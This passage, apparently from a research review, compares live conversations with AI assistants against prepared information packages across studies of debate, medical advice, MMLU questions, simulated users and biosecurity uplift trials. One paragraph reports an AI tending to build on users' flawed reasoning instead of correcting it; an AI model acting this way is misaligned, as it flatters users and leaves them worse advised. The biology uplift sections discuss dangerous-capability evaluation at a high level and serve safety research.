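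Judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters. They got 88% of questions right with the help of a debate, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. The debaters could use no more than 900 words in total, so a judge's questions could change only how they used those words, not the length of their case.

Khan and colleagues found this surprising, since judges could have directed the debate towards whatever they were unsure about. Perhaps the debaters were already attacking each other's cases, so the transcript contained objections and replies without the judge's help, or perhaps judges asked poor questions. The test phase produced 953 judgements across all versions of the experiment. If these were spread about evenly, a true difference of roughly six points between reading and joining in would still be possible.

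Khan and colleagues also tried a one-sided format, in which a single AI consultant argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. Judges' accuracy was 78%, and their most common failure was not getting the consultant to produce the key quotations. In the static form of this test, GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions and a human judge read the transcript. This resembles a replay arm in which the replayed questions came from a machine instead of another person.

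### When the assistant asks the questions

In the experiments described so far, the assistant had information that the participant needed. But in many everyday requests, users leave out details that the assistant needs. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to ask for such details. They rewarded it for recovering details that they had removed from descriptions of photographs. In tests with a simulated user who answered every question, the trained model recovered 78% of the removed details, compared with 28% for the original model. The trained model recovered 14% when it could not ask questions.

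Seventy-six people then each completed six rounds, three with each model. In a round, they looked at a photograph, described it and answered the assistant's questions for as long as they liked. The assistant then wrote a final description, and an image generator turned it into a picture. The trained assistant's questions raised the final description's similarity score against a full description of the photograph by 0.035, compared with 0.018 for the original model. Both gains are small on a scale with a maximum of 1, but the difference between them was statistically reliable.

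More interaction can't easily explain the improvement. With the trained assistant, people answered fewer questions per round than with the original (2.8 against 4.9) and finished sooner (440 seconds against 534), although they exchanged more words (267 against 195). In rounds where people answered at most one question, the two assistants did not differ significantly, as one would expect if the benefit came from the questions.

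The task that Pranav M R and colleagues used shows a limit of prepared information. Only the user knows which picture they want, so nobody else can write the missing details into a package in advance. The study did not compare talking with reading, because both groups had a conversation.

Questions from an assistant can also make people less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. AI models had written the answers in advance. Each person saw one answer that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one. Half the participants got the answers directly. The rest first answered two questions about their preferences, such as whether they would install the lock themselves, and got answers that respected those preferences.

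People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the answers they received, asked for fewer changes and accepted more answers unchanged, including faulty ones. They were more likely to accept a fault if a question had covered that part of the decision.

These people also got advice that suited them better, which might have led them to check it less closely even if the assistant had guessed their preferences without asking. To separate this effect from that of the exchange, Zheng and colleagues would have needed a group that received equally personal answers without the questions. Still, studies that use a prepared answer to test how well people catch an assistant's mistakes may overestimate how much users check when the real assistant asks questions first.

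### When a fixed text has been enough

Fixed texts have come closest to replacing a conversation when their writers could anticipate readers' questions and gave them enough to read. For example, health agencies already know parents' common worries about the HPV vaccine, and Khan's debaters raised each other's objections. Researchers can also learn what readers will ask by letting pilot users question the live system, then answer those questions in the text, much as Kruschel and colleagues did.

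Using a 200-word message in place of a nine-minute political conversation would have understated the chatbot's effect by roughly a third. Researchers who can't write a longer text could at least have the AI reply once to each person's own reasons, since Costello and colleagues found that one such reply probably kept most of the effect. Even the best general text will fail when the task depends on details that only the user has, because someone has to ask for them.

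None of the comparisons found that conversation generally improved accuracy over fixed text, but the evidence is limited. Alavi and Kruschel had too few participants to detect a moderate benefit, and Khan's judges worked from short transcripts about a single story at a time. The tasks also gave people few chances to get stuck in ways a writer couldn't have foreseen.

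## Deciding to ask, asking well and using the answer

In most of these conversation experiments, people had to talk to the assistant whether or not they wanted its help. Outside a study, they first have to decide to consult it. Then they have to get the relevant information out of it (elicitation) and put that information into their final answer (uptake). Leaving aside people who would have been right anyway, the chances multiply:

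Chance of benefiting = chance of consulting × chance that the session contains the information × chance of using it

In a hypothetical example, 70% of people consult a live AI system, 60% of those ask well enough to get the information they need, and 50% of those use it, so 21% of people benefit. With a prepared package, everyone consults the material, and the researchers decide how often it contains the information. If 95% of packages contain it and half of the people who receive it still use it, about 48% benefit.

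### Waiting for help

In *To Use or Not to Use*, Qiao, Vermeulen and colleagues (2025) tested how well people decide whether a tool is worth using. Their 508 participants filled in two "paint by numbers" grids of 225 cells as fast as they could, one by hand and the other with a simulated AI tool. The tool coloured the cells after a delay and left mistakes for participants to fix. Participants knew the delay (0 to 210 seconds) and the error rate (0% to 75%) in advance.

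Participants then stated the longest delay they would accept at a given error rate, and the highest error rate they would accept at a given delay. Qiao and colleagues compared these answers with each person's break-even point. For example, one person took 180 seconds to fill a grid by hand and 50 seconds to fix the tool's mistakes. The tool would have saved time with any delay under 130 seconds, but this person would wait only 45.

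People chose well when the tool was both fast and accurate, or slow and inaccurate. They tended to reject a middling tool that would have saved them time, such as one with 5–15% errors and a wait of 25 to 100 seconds. They were too willing to use a fast tool that got more than half the cells wrong, or an accurate one that took over two minutes. Two-thirds of people said they had estimated how long each method would take, but this group chose about as well as the rest.

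Some of this pattern could come from careless answers, which would count as underuse where nearly everyone should use the tool and as overuse where nearly nobody should. Some people said they enjoyed filling in the colours by hand, which is a reasonable motive even if it takes longer. Still, real users rarely know an assistant's delay and error rate in advance, so they probably choose less well than these participants did.

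### Asking for a hint

In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) had participants work out the order of six objects from logical clues. For 20 minutes in the middle of the session, two groups could choose on each puzzle whether to ask a simulated AI for a single hint. The hint gave the correct position of one object in one group and three objects in the other. Participants earned a fifth of a point less for solving a puzzle if they had used a hint. A control group had no AI. The analysis covered 132 people.

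The hints were always correct, though participants didn't know that. Of the 90 people who could ask for a hint, 30 never did. People who could ask for the one-object hint did so on 22% of puzzles. In the three-object group, people who had done worse in an opening test asked on 37% of puzzles, compared with 22% for those who had done better.

If Wu and colleagues had printed the hint on every puzzle, they would have measured its effect even on puzzles where nobody wanted it. Suppose, with invented figures, that people ask on 30% of puzzles, and that the hint adds two correct positions on those puzzles but would add only half a position on the others. Letting people ask for the hint then raises the average by 0.6 positions, while printing it on every puzzle raises the average by 0.95. Researchers who show everyone the hint therefore can't estimate the effect of letting people ask just by multiplying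 their result by how often people ask. Here that would give 0.29, which is too low because people ask where the hint helps most.

Choosing to ask may also affect what people learn. In a final round without hints, people who had asked on more than 40% of puzzles placed 4.15 of the six objects correctly, compared with 4.99 for people with similar early scores who had never asked. Matching on early scores doesn't rule out other differences, such as motivation. Good hints are less of a concern in the randomised comparison, where the three-object group did about as well in the final round as the control group. The one-object group did somewhat worse than the control group, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.08).

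People can also want advice and fail to get it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants could try to reveal an AI's recommendation by entering the correct code within a time limit. Researchers could therefore distinguish people who didn't want the advice from those who tried to get it and failed, which they couldn't do from a log of only the advice people saw.

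### Ten medical scenarios

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on how people ask an AI for help and use its answers, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They recruited 1,298 people in the UK and gave each up to two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, terrible headache on a night out. Participants chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the best action for each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

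Bean and colleagues randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control arm whose members used whatever they normally would at home. Most people in the control arm used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave each model the full scenarios directly and asked it the same questions. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition appeared.

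| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Loss in elicitation | 29.0 points | 32.2 points | 17.6 points |
| Loss in uptake | over 31.2 points | over 32.5 points | over 38.7 points |

Each loss is the difference between two neighbouring rows. For GPT-4o, the elicitation loss is 94.7 − 65.7 = 29.0 points and the uptake loss is 65.7 − 34.5 = 31.2 points. The uptake losses are minimums because 34.5% is an upper limit on the final answers. The conversation figures have a margin of error of about six points, so Command R+'s advantage in elicitation over the other two could partly be chance.

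The control arm's odds of naming a relevant condition (the chance of naming one divided by the chance of not naming one) were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If the chatbot users named one 34.5% of the time, the control arm did so about 48% of the time. Users of each of the three models chose the correct course of action about as often as the control arm, around 43% of the time overall, although the models alone averaged 56.3%.

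Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations to see what went wrong. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information, and in 7 of those 16 the user mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two people with the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

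The models also made mistakes that users could hardly have prevented. Two gave a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. Another focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case. Users' lack of skill therefore does not explain the whole elicitation loss. Part of it may also come from what users wanted to know. The researchers asked the models directly for relevant conditions, while a user who asked only what to do might get sensible advice without the name of a condition.

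Users had trouble using the chatbots' correct suggestions because these were mixed with irrelevant ones. The chatbots mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34.0% of these were relevant. Users listed 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. Some users may have known a relevant condition without the chatbot's help, in which case uptake of its suggestions was lower than the table implies.

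### What a package would have shown

Bean and colleagues could have saved GPT-4o's direct answer to each scenario and shown it to a fixed-information arm. They didn't, so any estimate of the result is hypothetical. One simple assumption is that readers would have used a relevant condition as often as GPT-4o's live users did, which was at most 53% of the time (34.5 ÷ 65.7). The saved answers would have contained a relevant condition 94.7% of the time, so about 50% of readers would have named one.

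Researchers who got that result would have concluded that GPT-4o's information was about as useful as ordinary searching. But in the actual trial, access to the chatbots made people worse at identifying conditions. Other assumptions about uptake change the conclusion again.

| Assumed uptake (hypothetical) | Package readers naming a relevant condition | Compared with about 48% in the control arm |
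|---|---|---|
| 40% | 38% | 10 points lower |
| 53% | 50% | 2 points higher |
| 80% | 76% | 28 points higher |

Uptake could well be higher with a package. A saved answer addresses the exact question participants must answer, whereas a chatbot may mention the right condition in passing, several messages before the end. Participants could also copy a package's whole list of conditions. Bean and colleagues counted an answer as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so copying would have brought the score close to 94.7%.

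It could also be lower. The 53% comes from conversations in which the right condition came up, and people in those conversations may have described their symptoms unusually well. A package would give the right condition even to people who had overlooked the decisive symptom, who may be less able to recognise that it is correct. People might also trust a chatbot's answer more when it responds to their own description. So we can't calculate the difference between live and package effects from the model-alone score and the live result without a further assumption about how people read.

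These three models date from 2024, and current ones are much stronger. But GPT-4o on its own named a relevant condition in almost 95% of cases, so a better model could hardly improve the package on this measure. A better model could improve the live result a lot if it asked about missing symptoms and stated its conclusion more clearly.

Doctors routinely ask such questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final one in 66 cases. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an assistant can take over some of this work by having 802 US adults prepare for a doctor's appointment with either a structured assistant or a minimally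 prompted chatbot, both built on the same language model. The structured assistant did better in blinded ratings by clinicians and in participants' own reports. Neither measure shows whether people reached a correct diagnosis, but the result suggests that how well an assistant draws out information depends on its design as well as on the user.

### How well model-alone scores predict results with users

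Medical scenarios are unusual because the user must pick out and describe symptoms. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) studied a simpler case in which the user already had a complete question. They had people answer 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of language models, either alone or with GPT-4o or the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They also gave both models each full question 50 times without a user. The table shows some of the results for people who could use the AI straight away.

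| Subject and model | People alone | Model alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school maths, GPT-4o | 41% | 85% | 70% |
| Conceptual physics, GPT-4o | 55% | 97% | 84% |
| Moral scenarios, GPT-4o | 73% | 72% | 79% |
| High school maths, Llama | 45% | 64% | 62% |
| Conceptual physics, Llama | 46% | 62% | 67% |
| Moral scenarios, Llama | 79% | 49% | 72% |

GPT-4o helped people a great deal in maths and physics, but they still scored well below the model alone. With Llama, people did about as well as the model alone in maths and much better in moral scenarios, where they could reject many of its mistakes. GPT-4o's average lead over Llama was 25 points when the models answered alone, 9 points when people could use the AI straight away, and 5 points when people had to try each question themselves first.

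Across individual questions, the correlation between the model-alone score and the score with users was about 0.45. Chang and colleagues calculated that, even with the limited number of answers they collected, it would have been at least 0.88 if people with the AI had matched the model's accuracy on each question. The model-alone score correlated even more weakly, at about 0.26, with uplift over people's unaided accuracy.

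Chang and colleagues found that the models' scores differed from the users' scores by an average of 21 points when the models had to answer with a single letter, and by 10 points when they could answer freely. Anyone preparing a package from model output should therefore let the model write as it would in an ordinary chat.

Chang and colleagues examined over 300 conversations in which the user gave a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always got right alone. GPT-4o had given the correct answer in 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43% and a wrong answer in 21%. Most of the failures were therefore in elicitation, often because the user asked a related question and left out something essential. In the medical trial, at least half of GPT-4o's total loss came from uptake. One likely reason for the difference is that the medical chatbots often suggested several conditions, while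 a chatbot's answer to a maths question points to one option.

Chang and colleagues disabled copying and pasting because people with a question of their own don't usually have a finished text to paste. This restriction probably increased the elicitation loss. It makes sense for everyday questions, but someone with a written exercise or an error message could paste it and get something close to the model-alone answer.

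### Simulated users

If a package is meant to contain what ordinary users would get from the assistant, researchers could have another AI play the user and save the conversations. This is much cheaper than recruiting people, but the simulated user has to leave things out and make mistakes the way people do.

Bean and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o play a patient without medical knowledge in 300 conversations with the three models. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with under 34.5% for real users. The simulated patients also varied too little: in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they were either always right or always wrong about the course of action.

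Simulated patients' results poorly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard. For choosing a course of action, a scenario that was 10 points easier for simulated patients was only 2 to 3 points easier for real ones. For naming conditions, the two sets of results had no visible relationship. With only ten scenarios per model, a weak relationship could have gone undetected, but a close match would have shown up.

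Chang and colleagues got a similar result from their simulator. Before training on real conversations, it greatly overestimated how well people would do because it didn't reproduce their mistakes. Its scores also correlated less with real users' scores (0.41 for GPT-4o and 0.39 for Llama) than the scores from giving the model the full question did (0.49 and 0.61). After training on conversations about 237 of the questions, the simulator reached correlations of 0.63 and 0.65 on other questions. This was a clear gain over giving the full question for GPT-4o but a small one for Llama, and it required the human data that simulation was supposed to replace.

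More recent work finds the same weakness. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found the simulators too cooperative, which made the AI systems look more successful than they were with people. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) lists early disclosure of information as a known failure. For example, a simulated patient that volunteers every symptom in its opening message removes much of the need to ask questions.

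Simulation can also underestimate an assistant's performance. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on simulated customer-service tasks. Simulation overestimated success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest. It was least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Because the error varies, researchers can't correct a simulated result by subtracting a constant.

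### When people did better than the AI alone

People with an assistant sometimes do better than the assistant alone. Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants*, asked 112 people nine questions about a flight manual of more than 400 pages. The assistant searched the manual for relevant passages and used a language model of one of three sizes to write an answer from them. With each of the three models, people scored significantly higher than the assistant did when the researchers gave it each question once.

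Participants could see the questions, and most began by pasting one into the chat. If that didn't work, they split the question up, added context or gave the assistant a passage they had found in the manual, which they also had. They used the assistant alone for 66% of answers and combined it with the manual for 25%. The researchers' baseline had only one attempt, with no person to notice a poor result.

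This comparison is fair for someone choosing between a single automatic answer and an assistant that people can question. It is less informative about the value of conversation, because people also had the manual and could make several attempts. An AI that could search repeatedly and check its own answer might have done as well as they did.

In the manual study, a package made from the assistant's single answers would probably have underestimated the benefit of live use. The assistant's first answer could be improved, and people had a way to check it. In the medical trial, the hypothetical GPT-4o package would have overestimated the benefit. The model's direct answers were almost always right, and users often left out information the model needed.

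Checking didn't always help. People did worst on a question about how long an aeroplane takes to turn around at standard rate. The assistant often gave the time for a full 360-degree circle. Even when this was clear from the text, many people failed to notice that turning around takes only 180 degrees, and copied the wrong time.

### Skill with AI

Some people get much more from the same assistant than others. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025) found that technical experience was the strongest predictor of how well data science students did on homework with AI. The experienced students gave clearer context and split tasks into parts, while novices tended to turn to the AI once they were stuck. Experienced students would probably have done better without AI too, so this doesn't show that their prompting caused the better results.

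Poor input can also lead to poor advice. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 people ranked items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI. According to the preliminary results, people with worse initial rankings got worse advice, because the AI tended to build on their reasoning instead of correcting it. A package gives everyone the same text, so it could exaggerate how much a live assistant would help people who start with worse answers.

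General experience with chatbots may matter less than expected. In the flight manual study, it made no significant difference to people's scores with any of the three models. But pasting a ready-made question takes little skill, so experience might matter more when people have to describe a problem themselves.

Training can change how people ask an AI for help, but there is little evidence that it improves their results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) tested a short workshop with middle-school students working on science problems. Students who attended accepted vague prompts less often and asked more follow-up questions. They did modestly better on the task, but scores were low in both groups. Untrained students lost marks when they replaced a well-written prompt with their own, so encouraging people to rewrite prompts can make their results worse if they don't know which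 details to keep.

Using the answer well may be harder to teach than asking well. In the data science study, demonstrations and extra time improved students' prompts, but students still found it difficult to judge the AI's output. *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (2026) argues that AI literacy mainly helps people use the output, not ask for it. The evidence for this is weak, because only one of the study's 20 measures differed significantly between groups, which could easily happen by chance.

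Researchers running a live trial have to decide whether to train participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, summarises advice from people who have run uplift trials. Many of them said that participants use AI less than researchers expect. For example, participants may not know that they can upload a photograph of a laboratory experiment and ask what went wrong. Others had seen participants rely on the AI too much and forget that they could also search the internet.

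Most of the practitioners thought participants should be trained to use AI or already familiar with it if a trial is meant to find the most a model could contribute. McCaslin and colleagues warn against training only the group with AI access, because the training might also teach that group something about the subject. They suggest that training both groups could avoid many such problems.

Suppose the control arm would score 40% untrained and 45% after a course that happens to include useful facts about the task. If trained people with AI score 60%, comparing them with an untrained control arm gives an effect of 20 points, but 5 of those come from the course. Training both arms gives the correct effect of AI access for people who have taken the course, which is 15 points. The effect could be larger or smaller for people who haven't taken it. To measure both effects, a trial has to randomise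 training as well as access.

If such a trial also includes a fixed-information arm, participants in that arm should take the course too. They don't write prompts, but a course that teaches people to question an AI's answer could change how they use the information they are given. If only the live arm took the course, a difference between the two arms could come from the course instead of from live use.

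## Misuse-risk trials, hands-on tasks and assistants that act

Governments and AI companies want to know whether a model could help non-experts do something dangerous, such as make a biological weapon. Researchers can't test this directly, because they can't recruit real attackers or let volunteers make a pathogen. Instead, they give ordinary people harmless proxy tasks that require similar skills, as Vaccaro, Song and colleagues recommend in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026).

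With prepared information, participants in misuse-risk trials never handle a model without its safeguards, and researchers can check every word before anyone reads it. These studies still need proxy tasks as much as live trials do, because a good information package about a dangerous task would itself be dangerous.

### Present users and skilled users

A misuse-risk trial can estimate the present-user effect, which is the difference that access to a model makes to people who use AI as they do today. It can also estimate the skilled-user ceiling, which is the most that people could achieve with the same model once they had learned to use it well.

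The ceiling, meaning what skilled users could achieve with a model, matters most when a developer can't reverse a release. METR, which evaluates AI systems, published lessons from a researcher who helped run a large laboratory trial (METR, 2026). If a later trial finds that a model is more dangerous than expected, a company that still controls access can tighten the safeguards, but one that has published the model for anyone to download can't. That company needs to know the ceiling before release.

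METR points out that a live trial measures the model's capability combined with the participants' skill at using it. If novices fail, the model may lack the necessary knowledge, or the novices may not have known how to get it. When an expert in prompting prepares the information package, participants no longer need that skill, so the result should be closer to the most help the model could give. It may overstate the help that present users would get, but in this field that is the safer mistake. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that overlooking a dangerous model does more harm than a false alarm.

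This argument depends on the package not understating what a skilled user could do with a live assistant. Live trials in biology suggest that the package might be a reasonable substitute for the assistant when participants answer written questions, but a much poorer one when they do laboratory work.

### Biology questions on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of difficult, computer-based biology problems. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. They could use several leading models from mid-2025 in the AI condition and only the internet in the other.

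The paper's main result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, but the interval around this figure, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so people with AI were about three and a half times as accurate, which is still a very large effect. The written-test results come from only ten people, who alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47 people did the longer tasks, usually one each.

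On several tests, models that received the questions directly did better than novices who could use models.

| Test | Novices with AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% on average |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 10.7% on average, 21.1% for the best |

On the first two tests, a package of the models' own answers could have raised novices' scores well above what they achieved in live use, provided they accepted the answers. The package would then have overstated the present-user effect, as it would have in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues. The loss in live use probably had a different cause here, because these novices had the full questions in writing and didn't have to decide which details to mention. Most tried to verify what the models told them,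 and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, so some of the loss may come from novices rejecting good answers.

Humanity's Last Exam is an exception because novices with AI beat even the best model alone. The novices could compare several models and use one that searched the web, whereas each model alone had a single attempt. If this explains their lead, a package of single answers would fall short of even the present-user effect. Part of the lead may not reflect skill with AI, because some participants found the exam's questions posted online, which led Zhang and colleagues to stop collecting data on it early.

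One of the eight sets, a long virology problem, comes close to a test of prepared information because everyone received the published paper that documented the method they needed. People with only the internet scored 58.2% and people with AI scored 53.4%, not a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the AI had less to add because people could read the paper instead of searching for the right source.

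This explanation is plausible, but the comparison has serious flaws. The researchers accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions, and the models sometimes refused to help. The models also didn't receive the paper. Every group of participants had it, so the study can't show how much it helped. The study does suggest that AI access can add little when the control arm already has the crucial document. An expert package might contain the same document, in which case its readers would do about as well as people who had both the document and AI.

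### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest trial of hands-on work found a much smaller effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Its 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They got goals but no instructions for reaching them.

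The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading AI models with the safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet without AI. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before they were assigned to a group. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). Because so few people finished, the estimate is imprecise, and the success rate with AI could have been anywhere from about a quarter to 2.6 times the rate without it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest planning safety trials around the smallest effect that would cause concern, and give a fivefold increase as an example. By that standard, the result is fairly reassuring about mid-2025 models used by people like these participants, although it doesn't rule out a doubling of the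 success rate.

The AI group also had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Of the people with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059), and they did so about six days sooner.

A moderate benefit on each task can be hard to detect by counting only the people who complete them all. If people had a 40% chance of completing each of three independent tasks, 6.4% would complete all three. Raising each chance to 50% would nearly double that figure to 12.5%. But with 75 people in each group, we would expect about five finishers in one group and nine in the other, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The interval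 ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so they couldn't rule out no effect.

Experts and experienced forecasters had expected AI to help much more than it did. They predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts. They thought the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit from AI.

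A smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had given weak evidence of a benefit. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, randomly divided ten employees without laboratory experience into two groups of five, one with ChatGPT o1 and the internet and the other with the internet alone. Four people with ChatGPT and three without it finished a harmless three-day procedure within two attempts. A laboratory test confirmed the intended product for three of the four with ChatGPT and two of the three without it.

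A difference of one person gives almost no information about the size of an effect. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, sometimes by suggesting how to word another prompt, so the result mixes the AI's help with human help. The researchers' observations from the pilot are more useful. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak told volunteers to press red buttons on equipment that had none. The text version used in the final study seemed to avoid this problem, but its long answers slowed people down. An expert preparing a package would have removed both the instructions about nonexistent buttons and the excess words, so its readers would have had an easier time than the people who used the live assistant.

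### Why written instructions fall short at the bench

Some laboratory know-how is hard to put into words. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) describe several kinds of tacit knowledge, which people pick up mainly through experience. One kind is physical, such as a steady hand. Another is expert judgement that someone could write down but usually hasn't. A package can include this judgement if its author thinks of it, but people can't develop a physical skill just by reading about it.

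Video may help more than text. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as their most useful resource, above any single AI model. A package can include video, so this finding points to a limit of written information more than of prepared information in general. It is also a reason to give the control arm its usual access to video, because the package's measured benefit might otherwise include the effect of demonstrations that are already free online.

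Jia and colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio argue that people overestimate how hard the manual work is. They estimate that basic techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, while learning to diagnose problems that no manual covers takes years. More than half of Active Site's internet group learned to grow cells within eight weeks, which fits their view. A trial that lasts one afternoon could therefore make the manual work look much harder than it would be for a determined person with months to practise.

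Troubleshooting is harder to prepare for than technique, because the relevant facts don't exist when the author writes the package. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that routine laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. A package can list common failures and their remedies, but a novice may be unable to match what is in the dish to an entry in the list. A live model can try to identify the failure from the participant's photograph, which a package can't do.

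Participants also can't ask about a problem they haven't noticed, such as a sample that looks wrong, whether help comes from a list or a chatbot. Active Site's participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 850 over the 37 sessions that people attended on average. Many of these prompts probably concerned the state of that day's work, yet 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. People who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so the missing images may not have mattered much. However, this comparison was not randomised, and people may have turned to images when they were in trouble.

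Other evidence also suggests that AI helps less with laboratory work than with work at a computer. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that reached this conclusion about professional researchers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares the digital and laboratory results and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital work. Comparing the two main trials can't establish this, though, because Zhang and colleagues scored single problems, while Hong and colleagues' main measure required success at three long tasks. Hong and colleagues would probably have found a smaller effect even if everything had taken place on a computer.

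Wrong advice also explains part of the laboratory result. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined participants' conversations and notebooks for one core task, in which people had to choose materials and a method before starting the practical work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, so practical skill looked like the main obstacle. But many had also requested wrong materials, and only 29 people used the right materials and a workable method in their last attempt. The success rate for the practical part may therefore have been as high as 41%.

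A package with the right plan might have helped many of the others. Sixty people in the AI group requested materials. If all of them had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the 41% rate, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found the right plan may also have been better at the practical work. But it shows how a package could overstate the present-user effect even in a hands-on task, because live users had to work with the model's mistakes, while an expert preparing the package would have caught them.

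### Testing the case for an expert package

Catching mistakes also creates a problem for the ceiling. A biology expert who prepares a package contributes both skill with AI, which novices might acquire over the next few years, and knowledge of biology, which helps the expert recognize a wrong answer and ask again. If the expert corrects the text, the package contains information that the model never supplied. Even if every word comes from the model, the expert used knowledge of biology to choose which words to keep.

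Suppose 40% of novices succeed with an information package prepared by someone who is good with AI but knows little biology, and 60% succeed with one prepared by a biologist using the same model. The first figure is closer to what a practised novice could obtain. The extra 20 percentage points come from the biologist's judgement, and they matter when the threat is instead a person with some training who wants help with the rest. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers.

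Another limitation of the package is that its readers still judge and apply the information as novices, even though they no longer have to ask good questions. People who had used AI for years might be better at spotting a doubtful answer and checking it against another source. They could also keep asking questions as problems arose, as the bench work shows. An expert package can therefore understate the most that users could achieve with AI, which is a more dangerous error than overstating it when deciding on release.

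A trial with a prepared package is therefore better at showing that a model adds risk than at showing that it is safe. If novices succeed with the package and fail with ordinary internet access, the model can supply information that makes a difference, and its developer has reason to worry about skilled users. But if novices fail with the package, the developer can't conclude that the model is safe, because a skilled user with live help might have solved the problem that stopped them or taken another route. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed similarly said of live trials that finding no uplift on one route to a harmful outcome doesn't rule out the others.

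Failure with a good package is more informative for short written problems, because there is little to troubleshoot. Even then, the package should draw on several attempts and several models, since novices on Humanity's Last Exam did better than any individual model's one-shot answers.

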